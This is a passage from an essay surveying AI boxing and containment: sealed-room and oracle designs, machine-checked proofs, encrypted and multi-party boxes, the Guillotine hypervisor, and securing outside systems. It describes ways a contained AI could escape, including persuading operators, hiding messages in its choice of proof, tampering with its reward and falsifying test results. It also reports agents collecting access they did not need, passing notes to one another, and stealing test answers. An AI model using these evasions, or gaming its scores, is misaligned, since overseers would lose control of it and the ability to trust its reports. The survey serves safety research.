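If the AI persuades the operator to carry a message to an accomplice outside, the operator still has to open the door first. By then the AI has received all the reward it cares about, so nothing that happens outside can increase its reward for that episode. Persuading the operator to leave early could only reduce it. The design therefore targets premise 5, that the AI would have reason to use people's weaknesses to affect the world outside. It should work even if the operator is gullible and the AI can see exactly how to take over the world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) keeps the same room and the same rule about the door.

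For this to work, the AI has to learn from experience that outside events cannot affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that the AI might suppose its reward is the number the operator enters, or it might suppose its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain part of the computer's memory. The two theories make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an AI that believed the second might try to trick the operator into having somebody tamper with the memory later.

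The AI cannot use experience to choose between these theories, so the design makes it favour those that need less memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs 20 more units than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Cohen and colleagues assume that keeping track of the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory, so the dangerous theories should get less weight.

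Given that assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that the AI will probably stop using dangerous theories for good at some point. They can make this as close to certain as they like by choosing a small enough β. Their evidence for the assumption is modest, and they do not claim that it settles the matter. In ten simple simulated tasks, the smallest successful programs had 8 to 24 units in their widest layer when the task was small, and 400 to 1,600 when it was large.

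The theorem also doesn't establish when the AI becomes safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This argument is plausible but gives a much weaker guarantee than the theorem, and a single early failure could be enough for the AI to escape.

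Nobody can run this AI in any case, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Today's AI systems are trained on rewards, but they do not necessarily pursue only the reward. In July, some of OpenAI's agents collected access that was of no use for their own tasks. Putting such a system in the sealed room would give it a short-term reward without ensuring that it cared only about the short term.

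In the design by Cohen and colleagues, the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider this risk smaller than the one a coal miner or an astronaut faces at work, and they think a nation or a large company could afford the room.

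The operator eventually leaves with an answer. Since the AI earns reward for convincing the operator, it has reason to give a convincing answer whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again. They suggest sending in a team to ask the AI for the best argument against its earlier proposal. That seems too relaxed for some questions, such as how to design a vaccine, where people may discover the mistake only after millions have taken it. But the harm would be an accident, and the AI would have no reason to make it as large as possible or to hide it once the episode was over.

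The AI could also threaten to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defense works if the operator knows which actions to avoid.

The design also makes long projects harder. An AI that cares only about today's episode has no reason to suggest an experiment whose results will arrive next month, so people would have to plan the research themselves.

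### Oracles scored on answers nobody reads

An oracle AI can be similarly uninterested in its readers without a vault. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested resetting the oracle to its original state after each important answer. It then couldn't get to know its questioner over many conversations, or make bargains and threats about future ones. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act in the world, but could still be dangerous. A reset also fails if the AI can leave notes for itself elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did for each other in the package service.

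Armstrong and O'Rorke later proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which has no reason to influence anyone through its answers. It works like this:

1. People ask a question whose true answer they will learn later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anybody will read it.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, say in one case out of a hundred.
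4. If the device hides the answer, people wait for the true result and score the oracle on its accuracy. If they read the answer, the score is 0 whatever happens.

The oracle's expected score is therefore

*0.01 × (expected accuracy when nobody reads the answer)*

An answer that nobody reads cannot change the result, so the oracle does best by forecasting what would happen without the answer. For the company whose profit depends partly on the published prediction, the oracle would predict 6, the profit without any prediction, instead of pushing the profit up to 10.5. If people then read the answer, the forecast will be too low, but the oracle did not choose it to steer the market.

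This design also targets premise 5, and unlike a few-bit limit it allows long answers. But it works only for questions whose answers people can score later. Hiding some answers is also a drawback when the subject is serious. If people ask for a warning of the next epidemic, they have to go without it in one case out of a hundred so that they can score it. Hiding answers less often reduces this problem but leaves fewer scored answers to train the oracle on.

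A counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded for manipulating its readers, but it could still be rewarded for cheating, so it needs an ordinary box too. OpenAI's models raised their test scores by stealing the answers, and an oracle that could reach the scoring system or the random device might do something similar.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list written by people. It is scored on that answer alone, so it gains nothing by giving a bad answer now to win influence later. If the oracle turns out to have other aims, the short list still limits the harm it can do. The counterfactual oracle lacks this limit because it can give long answers, which could say anything if it had the wrong aims.

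### Answers that a machine can check

People can use some answers without trusting the AI. They can state a theorem in a formal language and let the AI search for a proof, which a small program then checks line by line. If the proof passes, the program outputs "proved", and nobody has to read anything the AI wrote. This targets premise 3, because the AI's output goes to a program, which the AI can't persuade or wear down. The AI could still exploit a flaw in the checking program, so that program is part of the trusted base.

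People still have to state the theorem correctly. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a July post on a cryptography blog, warns that machine-checked proofs are highly sensitive to how people formulate the statement, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would qualify, because the programmer didn't also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Keepers have to find such gaps before the AI does, and they may miss some in a long specification.

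In other cases people can check an answer by trying it out. The same post describes an attack on a weakened version of the digital signature scheme HAWK. The attack ran in a few hours, and anyone could run the code to see whether it recovered the secret keys. Such a test is very convincing, but when the code comes from a boxed AI, the test runs a program the AI wrote, so it has to take place in a second box that releases only the result.

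Reading a correct proof can also be risky. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the AI chooses which one to give. If a proof has 20 places where either of two steps would do, the AI can use those choices to send a 20-bit message. Keepers can avoid this by releasing only the word "proved", or by asking for something with a single correct form, such as the prime factors of a number in increasing order. However, releasing only "proved" leaves out the explanation of why the theorem is true, which is often why mathematicians want a proof.

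Even then, the AI can refuse to answer. If it can prove two theorems but submits only one proof, it influences which line of research people follow. This gives it much less power than free text would, and its keepers can reduce that power further by not treating a missing proof as evidence that a theorem is false.

### Running the AI in encrypted form

Even with a strict filter, a box's hardware gives off heat and radio waves that might carry information. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed dealing with this by encrypting the AI itself, using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

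In a toy version of homomorphic encryption, the owner of the numbers 3 and 5 hides them by adding a secret key, 100, to each. A helper who sees only 103 and 105 can add them to get 208. The owner subtracts the key twice and gets 8, and the helper never learns the original numbers. This toy scheme is far too weak to use and can only add. A fully homomorphic scheme can add and multiply as often as needed, which is enough to run any program. Shortly before Christiano wrote, Craig Gentry had shown that such a scheme exists if a certain mathematical problem is hard enough.

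Christiano's box works as follows:

1. The keepers encrypt the AI's program and all the data it needs.
2. A computer runs the encrypted program, with the secret key kept well away from it. The AI's output is encrypted too.
3. The keepers stop the AI and run an automatic test on the encrypted output.
4. They decrypt one bit, which shows whether the output passed.
5. If it passed, they decrypt the result. Otherwise they decrypt nothing more.

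Good encryption makes an encrypted AI indistinguishable from an encrypted harmless program to anyone without the key. If the AI could affect the outside world in a detectable way, an observer could use that effect to tell the two apart. So unless the encryption is broken, the AI has no detectable effect. This guarantee covers even physical channels that nobody has thought of, which an ordinary proof about software cannot do.

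The keepers still have to use the secret key for steps 4 and 5. Christiano noted that a computer using the key might leak traces of it as radiation. Whoever holds the key can also decrypt the AI and release it, so the scheme still has a gatekeeper, but this gatekeeper never talks with the AI and sees only output that has passed the test.

Christiano wanted the AI to design a successor that a program could certify as friendly. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this was very unlikely to work. The proof methods he had in mind were meant to preserve good intentions while trusted people built an AI, and checking a finished AI from a hostile superintelligence would need much stronger methods. Christiano replied that finding a proof is usually harder than checking one, and that the AI could find it. He accepted that formally defining "friendly" might be as hard as the original problem, and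 wrote that "the weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine". The box is therefore more convincing for a factoring problem than for designing a friendly successor, which was its intended use.

Later critics have focused on its cost. Estimates of how much fully homomorphic encryption slows a program range from a thousandfold to a millionfold. The low figure happens to match Yudkowsky's 1998 guess for a Java sandbox. At that rate, a one-day calculation would take almost three years, and at the high figure more than 2,700 years. Special chips could reduce the slowdown, but even a tenfold slowdown would multiply the cost of some of the most expensive computing in the world. A developer with competitors has little reason to pay the extra cost voluntarily.

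*A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a July 2026 reply to Christiano, proposes secure multi-party computation, a faster method that needs no unproved mathematical assumption. Several people each hold part of the data and work on it together, without any of them learning what the data is.

To split the secret number 5 among three people, its owner picks a random straight line that starts at a height of 5, such as 5 + 2*x*, and gives each person the height at one point. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, the heights are 7, 9 and 11. One height does not reveal where the line starts, but any two do. For a second secret, 4, the owner might pick 4 + 3*x*, which gives 7, 10 and 13. When each person adds their own two numbers, the results are 14, 19 and 24, which lie on a line that starts at 9, the sum of the two secrets. Multiplication takes an extra round of messages. Real systems use a kind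 of arithmetic in which one person's number reveals nothing at all about the secret.

In a demonstration, a simple grid simulation ran only three times slower with this method than without it. A large AI model would be a harder test, because the computers have to exchange messages whenever they multiply secrets. The method also assumes that all three people follow the protocol and that no two of them pool their shares, since any two could reconstruct the AI. The box therefore depends on people again, but they see only random-looking numbers, so the AI has no way to persuade them. They might still be tempted to pool their shares because the AI is valuable.

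### What the cryptographic findings of 2026 affect

An encrypted box is only as secure as its encryption, and AI has recently become good at finding flaws in encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods.

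According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. These are newer forms of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics. The statement does not mention homomorphic encryption. However, most homomorphic schemes and the main NIST standards both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This suggests, but does not prove, that the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect the encrypted box.

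Anthropic's separate findings about lattices themselves, published on 30 November, are more relevant to the encrypted box. The joint statement describes them as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that some lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption faster. Cryptographers had assumed these structured lattices were as hard to attack as unstructured ones. Anthropic's new method, which needs a quantum computer, exploits the structure and has the advantage when the lattices are extremely large.

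CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found the attack hopelessly impractical against the NIST standards. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions. The group expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten systems in use. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better attack on unstructured lattices even with a quantum computer.

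| Type of cryptography | Known effect of the 2026 findings |
|---|---|
| Some widely used internet cryptography | Weakened, but the companies have not said which systems or how badly |
| NIST's post-quantum standards | No practical attack |
| Structured lattices in general | Weaker against quantum computers at very large sizes |
| Unstructured lattices | No better attack |
| Homomorphic encryption | Depends on the scheme, and the practical effect is unknown |

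The last row matters most here. Popular homomorphic schemes use a structured lattice problem called Ring-LWE, and CIRG lists some versions of it among the problems the new method attacks. The method's advantage grows with a quantity called the degree, which two of the NIST standards fix at 256 but which is often in the thousands or tens of thousands in homomorphic schemes. The findings could therefore matter more for homomorphic encryption than for the standards. However, Ryan points out that other settings also strongly affect whether such an attack succeeds, so nobody can judge this from the degree alone.

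Like CIRG, Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need astronomical quantum resources to threaten deployed systems. She is a leading cryptographer, and she discloses that she co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has an interest in the answer.

An AI running in encrypted form on an ordinary computer would have no quantum computer to run this attack on. Builders who were still worried could switch to unstructured lattices, though these would make an already slow box slower. More generally, the encrypted box depends on a mathematical problem staying hard, and the AI may be better at mathematics than everyone who has studied that problem. The findings of 2026 make this worry more concrete. Multi-party computation avoids the worry because its secrecy does not depend on any mathematical problem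 being hard.

### Guillotine

The designs described so far suit an AI that answers occasional questions. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a box for a powerful AI that is already serving users. The box is a hypervisor, a program that runs simulated computers on a real one, combined with special hardware, physical emergency measures and a set of laws.

In an ordinary processor, the AI and the hypervisor, the software confining it, share parts of the same chip, and information can leak between them. Guillotine gives them separate processor cores and memory. The AI's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the AI, examine everything in its memory, and switch it off. To use a network or a disk, the AI leaves a request in a shared area of memory. The hypervisor examines the request and carries it out only if it seems reasonable.

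Mickens and colleagues also plan for people who make mistakes or come under pressure. They trust the administrators only partly, so important decisions need a vote. They expect that an AI might talk hardware technicians into altering the machine or adding equipment to it. The chips are therefore designed to reveal tampering, and inspectors must regularly check that the old hardware is intact and that nobody has installed anything new. If the other defences fail, administrators can physically disconnect the network cables or even flood the data centre.

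Guillotine also identifies itself to any machine it contacts, to warn that the machine may be dealing with a dangerous AI. It refuses connections from other Guillotine systems to stop several AIs from improving one another. That rule might not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, since they communicated through notes on a third machine. The hypervisor could have observed the notes, but a person or program would have had to recognise what they were.

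Detecting misbehaviour is the weakest part of the design. In its normal mode, Guillotine lets the AI receive any input and send any output, subject to monitoring. It relies on a separate detector, and Mickens and colleagues leave that detector's design open. A persuasive lie to a customer would get through unless the detector caught it. Guillotine therefore protects the people who run the machine much better than the people who use it.

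Guillotine would need new chips, a hypervisor formally proven correct, and laws that force developers to use both. Without the laws, developers who cut corners would be the least likely to adopt it. Its certificates and encrypted connections also use internet cryptography, so its builders would have to follow the move to post-quantum standards.

### What the designs cost

| Design | What it targets | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
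|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | The AI's motive (premise 5) | The operator believes a wrong answer | A vault, and an AI nobody can yet build |
| Counterfactual oracle | The AI's motive (premise 5) | The oracle cheats on its score | Only questions people can score later |
| Few-bit oracle | The width of the channel (premise 2) | A listed option is worse than it looks | Only answers people have already listed |
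| Machine-checked answers | The reader's weaknesses (premise 3) | People state the problem wrongly | Only problems with an exact statement |
| Encrypted box | Hidden leaks and unchecked output (premise 3) | The test is weak or the encryption fails | Thousandfold slowdown or worse |
| Guillotine | Hardware leaks and manipulated staff (premise 3) | Users trust harmful output | New chips and new laws |

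Several of these designs would work better together. A developer could put a counterfactual oracle in an encrypted box, so that it had no reason to manipulate its readers and no easy way to reach its scoring system. In the sealed room, a proof checker could replace the operator for mathematical questions. But a combination would keep the restrictions of each design, so it would only work for questions whose answers people can score later and a program can test.

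*The AGI Containment Problem* sorts containment into light, medium and heavy, according to how much it hinders the people developing the AI. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, while heavy ones severely reduce speed, convenience or usefulness. Every design in the table would be heavy for an AI meant for general use. The paper argues that developers with competitors are unlikely to accept such burdens, and recommends finding out how much safety lighter measures can provide.

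It proposes putting several different kinds of barrier around the AI, with alarms in the outer layers. An AI that found a flaw in the first barrier would then still face another, and might set off an alarm while working on it. This is an advantage over Java's sandbox, where one broken component was enough to break the whole. The layers help much less against an AI that escapes by persuading someone who reads its output, because it doesn't need to break any barrier. Laboratories also monitor what an AI does and use control protocols to limit the damage if it misbehaves, whether or not it is in a box.

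### A tool for testing

People disagree less about boxing once they agree on how long the box has to last. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, agree with Vinge and Yudkowsky that containment is "not a long-term solution". They see it as a tool for testing AIs while researchers develop two other kinds of safety, value learning and corrigibility. In value learning, an AI learns what people value and acts on it. A corrigible AI helps people find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both would not need a box, but Babcock and colleagues doubt that anyone would build one correctly at the first attempt.

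A box for testing has different requirements from a box for an oracle. Testers need records the AI cannot alter, and they must be able to repeat a run exactly and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that disconnecting a computer from the internet provides none of this. An AI in Atkins's secure room could still falsify its test results, and the staff might then release it in good faith.

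The box also has to be convenient. Babcock and colleagues worry that AI researchers will disable something important when an awkward container gets in their way. They suggest working with these researchers from the start, so that the container fits the tools they already use.

Boxing an AI for a limited period fits the weak conclusion, that a perfect sandbox is not enough, because the box only has to reduce the risk while researchers develop something better. But temporary boxing doesn't answer Brown's first objection of 1998, that the AI might fool its testers. *The AGI Containment Problem* predicts that an AI that knows it is being tested will want to pass, even if it lacks the quality being tested for. Good behaviour in the box is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour outside, and the time is useful only if researchers also find another way to examine an AI's aims.

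In their 2026 statements, the laboratories mostly treat isolation as a stage before release. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities "to learn what they can do before we release them". Most of the tests that went wrong that summer had a similar purpose.

Babcock and colleagues held a similar view, but in 2017 they thought human-level AI might be decades away. They wanted independent experts to use that time to find the flaws in a container before anyone depended on it. The laboratories now test new models every few months, and UK AISI's experience with internet access shows how easily a decision that was sound for one generation of models can carry over to the next.

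Laboratories also have to contain what their models discover. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses and tightened security around their most capable models. But they note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research and may find the same weaknesses. The restrictions are useful mainly because they give defenders time to move to post-quantum cryptography. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

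## Making the surroundings secure instead

Moving to post-quantum cryptography repairs part of a box's surroundings rather than the box itself, and some researchers would put most of the effort into such repairs. If the people and systems outside had no weakness that an AI could use, premise 3 would be false and the argument would fail, however capable the AI was. A box also restrains only the AI inside it, whereas fixing a hospital's software makes the hospital harder to attack for criminals, foreign governments and any AI that somebody else has released.

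### Why the world would need more than one perfect box

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue that trustworthy computer security is a precondition for reducing the risks from advanced AI. Like Brown, they allow for a first AI in "an impenetrable virtual box". But they expect the knowledge of how to build such AIs to spread quickly, and some people to build their own and release them. Other systems would have to enforce any limits on those AIs, and the limits would be only as reliable as the computers enforcing them. Brown expected trouble from the AI in the box, whereas on this account the world would need protection from later AIs even if the first one never got out.

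Peterson and colleagues believe that computer scientists have had most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use a file or device only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. A text editor would get a token for the document its user had opened, so an attacker who took over the editor could damage that document but nothing else on the disk.

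The obstacle is getting organisations to adopt secure systems. Software worth trillions of dollars is built on foundations that nobody can make secure, and few organisations want to pay to rebuild it. A new company gains little from unusual security measures while attackers concentrate on bigger targets. By the time it is big enough to attract them, it can afford to manage its weaknesses without removing them. Even a disaster might not help. Peterson and colleagues expect frightened organisations to spend more on familiar methods that do not work and to avoid better ones as experimental.

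They would therefore gradually build secure systems inside the existing ones. Building codes similarly require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate them for other reasons. This approach is slow, but AI agents can now rewrite large programs in safer languages within days or months, which removes much of the cost. A safer language rules out whole classes of error, as Java's type safety did, but it does not fix exposed passwords or permissions that should never have been granted.

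### Machines that require a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes fitting dangerous equipment with secure hardware that checks a mathematical proof before every action. A machine that makes DNA, for example, would start only with a proof that the order met its safety rules. An untrusted AI could write the proof, as with machine-checked answers from a boxed AI. A checker for one well-known proof system takes only 300 lines of code.

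Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace some human decisions with hardware that enforces fixed conditions. An AI could probably manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so any small group with the power to cause a catastrophe becomes a target. Hardware could not be manipulated in these ways. People are also sometimes careless. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

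They argue that only a proof of safety is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property holds, a proof of it exists. If no proof exists, the property can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI might find out how. This reasoning is sound for a mathematical model of a computer, but it shows only that a violation is possible, and the AI would still have to find it. The real machine may also differ from the model. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

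Somebody also has to specify the security property correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a computer that met this specification would still have admitted OpenAI's agents in July, because they had valid credentials. It would also admit anyone who had talked an employee into revealing a password.

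Rules built into hardware also need updating, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest further rules for changing them, such as a voting procedure. An AI that could not persuade a machine to break its rules could then try to persuade the voters to change them.

### The RAND hypothesis

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research organisation, hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are "both sensible and feasible", though they do not claim that a perfect defence is possible. They reason that a superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so engineers can build defences on those limits.

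In a story that illustrates this, Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, the defenders take the secret keys offline, shield the equipment against radio leaks and adopt post-quantum encryption. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

Suppose the message is the digit 7 and the key is 5. Alice adds them, drops the tens and sends 2. Bob subtracts the key and recovers 7. AIvan sees only the 2, which could have come from any digit, for example 0 with a key of 2 or 1 with a key of 1. If every key was equally likely, the 2 contains no information about the message, so greater intelligence would not help AIvan work it out.

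AIvan could still try to persuade Alice or Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning routes round a security protocol, and hypothesise that persuasion might fail and would risk detection. Defenders could make it harder by requiring several people to approve an action or by splitting a secret among them. The aim is to make an attack take more time and effort, and to give people a chance to notice and respond.

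This is a reasonable way to protect a power station or a weapons store. It helps less with a boxed AI, because AIvan is an eavesdropper, while a boxed AI is one of the correspondents. Its keepers want to read what it sends, and encryption can't help them judge it well. The mathematical limits support the part of the hypothesis about machines, but the part about people depends on a guess about how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

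Some of these safeguards have also failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet virus damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers had no internet connection, and radio shielding can't stop someone from carrying a secret out of the room. Securing everything that an AI could turn into a weapon, from nuclear arsenals to water supplies and self-driving cars, would be an enormous job, and few governments have shown much interest in it. But it is still worth attempting, because it would help against AIs that no laboratory had put in a sandbox and against people who misuse obedient ones.

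The surroundings have to be secured before an AI spreads. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to offer a reliable way of stopping an AI that had already spread around the world. Shutting down parts of the internet, for instance, would disrupt essential services and probably miss some of the AI's copies.

### Wei Dai's two objections

Wei Dai's *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) explains a change of mind about whether better computer security would help against a hostile superhuman power. Dai had hoped it would, and began writing Crypto++, a free library of encryption software, shortly after reading a Vinge novel about such a power. The post responds to Nick Szabo, who had argued that only questions about computer security were useful. Szabo wrote that if people could defend against malicious software as well as they can encrypt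 a message, it would not matter how smart the software was or what goals it had.

Dai's first objection was that defenders had made real progress only in cryptography. Szabo had cited a 2004 report on protecting Windows XP from viruses, yet eight years later malicious software still easily infected the latest systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which exist to provide security, had contained serious flaws. The weaknesses that AI found in 2026 make cryptography look less secure too, though the newer standards have held up so far.

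The other objection is that "secure" is hard to define. Dai imagined a hostile AI sending an extremely convincing but wrong philosophical argument to the owner of an impregnable fortress, who then gives up his own goals and adopts the AI's. Nobody has breached the walls, yet it would be odd to call the owner secure. To say that the AI subverted him rather than taught him something, we need an account of what his goals were and which ways of changing them are legitimate. Dai concluded that fully solving security is not very different from solving "Friendliness", the problem of giving an AI good goals.

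This argument is convincing about complete security, but many useful protections are incomplete. A bank can require two signatures on a large payment without any theory of human goals. The rule stops one person from making the payment alone, whatever that person believes. But the bank can't use it to tell two officers with good reasons from two whom an AI has fooled, so Dai's problem still applies there.

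Szabo replied that the two most important subjects to study were computer security and law. Millions of people had developed law over more than a thousand years and tested it on people with very different values. A lawyer answered that individuals enforce the law, often with little interest in its finer points, and that legislators are its "backdoors" because they can overturn almost any rule that judges make. Another commenter said that financiers often outmanoeuvre their regulators, and suggested civilian control of armies as a closer comparison, since an army is stronger than the government it obeys. Rich countries have become better at controlling their armies, but the commenter credited changes in ideology and technology more than law. A superintelligence that could shape public opinion might undo such a change in ideology.

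### Attack and defence in 2026

The evidence since then is mixed. In November, Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that his examples included Linux, whose developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. But we can't tell from the number of repairs how many flaws are left, or whether people are finding flaws faster than developers can fix them.

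A fix also protects only the machines whose owners install it. In an earlier forecast for the years to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

Three weeks after Horne's speech, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. As Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses were new. But an AI could take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

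This supports the case for repair, with two reservations. Attackers who can get in through a forgotten key do not need to try anything harder, so their current methods do not show what they could do if everybody followed good practice. The NCSC also described the attackers' tools as noisy and easy to detect, but it would be less likely to hear about a quiet attack.

On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test on a better-defended simulated company network, with strong security controls. The testers had planted a way into an earlier network, but they did not plant one in this network. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July incidents, failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every run they completed.

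KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, with a typical GPT-6.2 Astra success costing an estimated $168. The network had taken five months to build. Its defences stopped every attempt by an earlier model but none by these two, though all three models came out between July and November.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways. It had no security staff to notice an intruder, and the testers accidentally gave the models extra access at the start. They had also switched off the models' usual safeguards. The NCSC said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it thought the latest models could possibly, and perhaps likely, break into some British company networks.

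The NCSC's first piece of advice was to disconnect from the internet anything that does not need to be online. This works even against flaws that nobody has discovered, which a repair cannot do. It also isolates an AI's possible targets, just as boxing isolates the AI.

### Why a partial repair may stop one AI and not another

Suppose there are 1,000 usable routes into the systems around an AI. A moderately capable AI has a 0.1% chance of finding each one, and a superintelligence has a 50% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one route is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the chance for each route and *n* is the number of routes left.

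| Routes left after repairs | Moderately capable AI finds one | Superintelligence finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |

Closing 990 of the 1,000 routes makes the moderately capable AI about sixty times less likely to get through, but barely changes the superintelligence's chances. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. An attacker needs only one route, so if it is very good at finding routes, nearly all the benefit comes from closing the last few. Defenders cannot tell when only a few are left, because they can count only the routes they know about.

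Real repairs may favor stopping weaker attackers even more, because people tend to find and close the easiest routes first, which are the ones a weaker attacker would have used. That leaves the routes that only a stronger attacker could find.

Proofs are valuable because they can close every route of a certain kind at once, including those nobody has thought of. They are practical only for small systems now, so it makes sense to start where failure would be worst. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, followed by the chips that run powerful AIs and the factories that make them. A superintelligence might still escape its sandbox then, but it would have fewer ways to do irreversible harm.

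### Procedures for people

Since people can't be rewritten in a safer language as software can, the equivalent repair is to limit the harm one mistaken person can do. Without making anyone harder to fool, an organisation can give each employee only the access the job requires, require a second approval for dangerous actions, and have staff confirm unusual requests through a separate channel.

Peterson and colleagues point out that software engineers and managers share the problem of getting an agent to carry out a request as intended. They list six techniques: selecting the agent, inspecting how it works, limiting what it may do, explaining the request clearly, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Each makes up for weaknesses in the others. For example, limits on access don't stop a technician who gains by misusing the access he needs, but monitoring might catch him.

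Reporting an AI's attempts at persuasion matters as much as refusing them. Suppose an AI must persuade three people in turn, and can keep trying each one until that person either agrees or reports it. If each attempt has a 20% chance of persuading the person and a 30% chance of being reported, the AI persuades any one person 40% of the time and all three only about 6% of the time. If those chances are 90% and 1%, it persuades all three about 97% of the time. Like the vote of three gatekeepers, this procedure works well only against the less persuasive AI.

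Procedures also become less effective over time. A second approver who signs everything adds delay but no safety, like the browser users who were expected to click "Okay" every time. Warnings and training may help, but a laboratory can give them only to its own staff. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends strong safety cultures, containment measures that people can deploy quickly, and better coordination between developers and governments. Coordination was lacking even within OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

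### Giving defenders the strongest models

Schneier argued in August 2026 that defenders need the most capable AI available. Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the attack on its systems, because both companies restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity. It used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. Schneier expects newer models to attack software that older ones wrote, and he wants the American government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced cyber abilities.

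Schneier accepts that a model that is good at defence is also good at attack, but he thinks restrictions mostly hurt defenders, because attackers can use open models that are only a few months behind. Laboratories could give vetted defenders early access. Some American companies already have it, but Schneier suspects that Hugging Face was left out because of its French origins. Access alone would not put defenders on equal terms with attackers. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

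Schneier's advice suits a world in which attackers and defenders have models of similar ability. The first superintelligence might have no equal outside its box, so the strongest defender would be the AI that people were trying to contain. They could ask it to find and repair flaws in the world's software. That might close escape routes faster than people could, but it would also put programs written by an untrusted AI on machines everywhere, which is what Brown warned Atkins about in 1998. Asking only for a list of flaws would be safer, because people could confirm each one and write the repair themselves. But they could not confirm that the list was complete, and an AI that wanted to escape would have reason to omit the flaws it planned to use.
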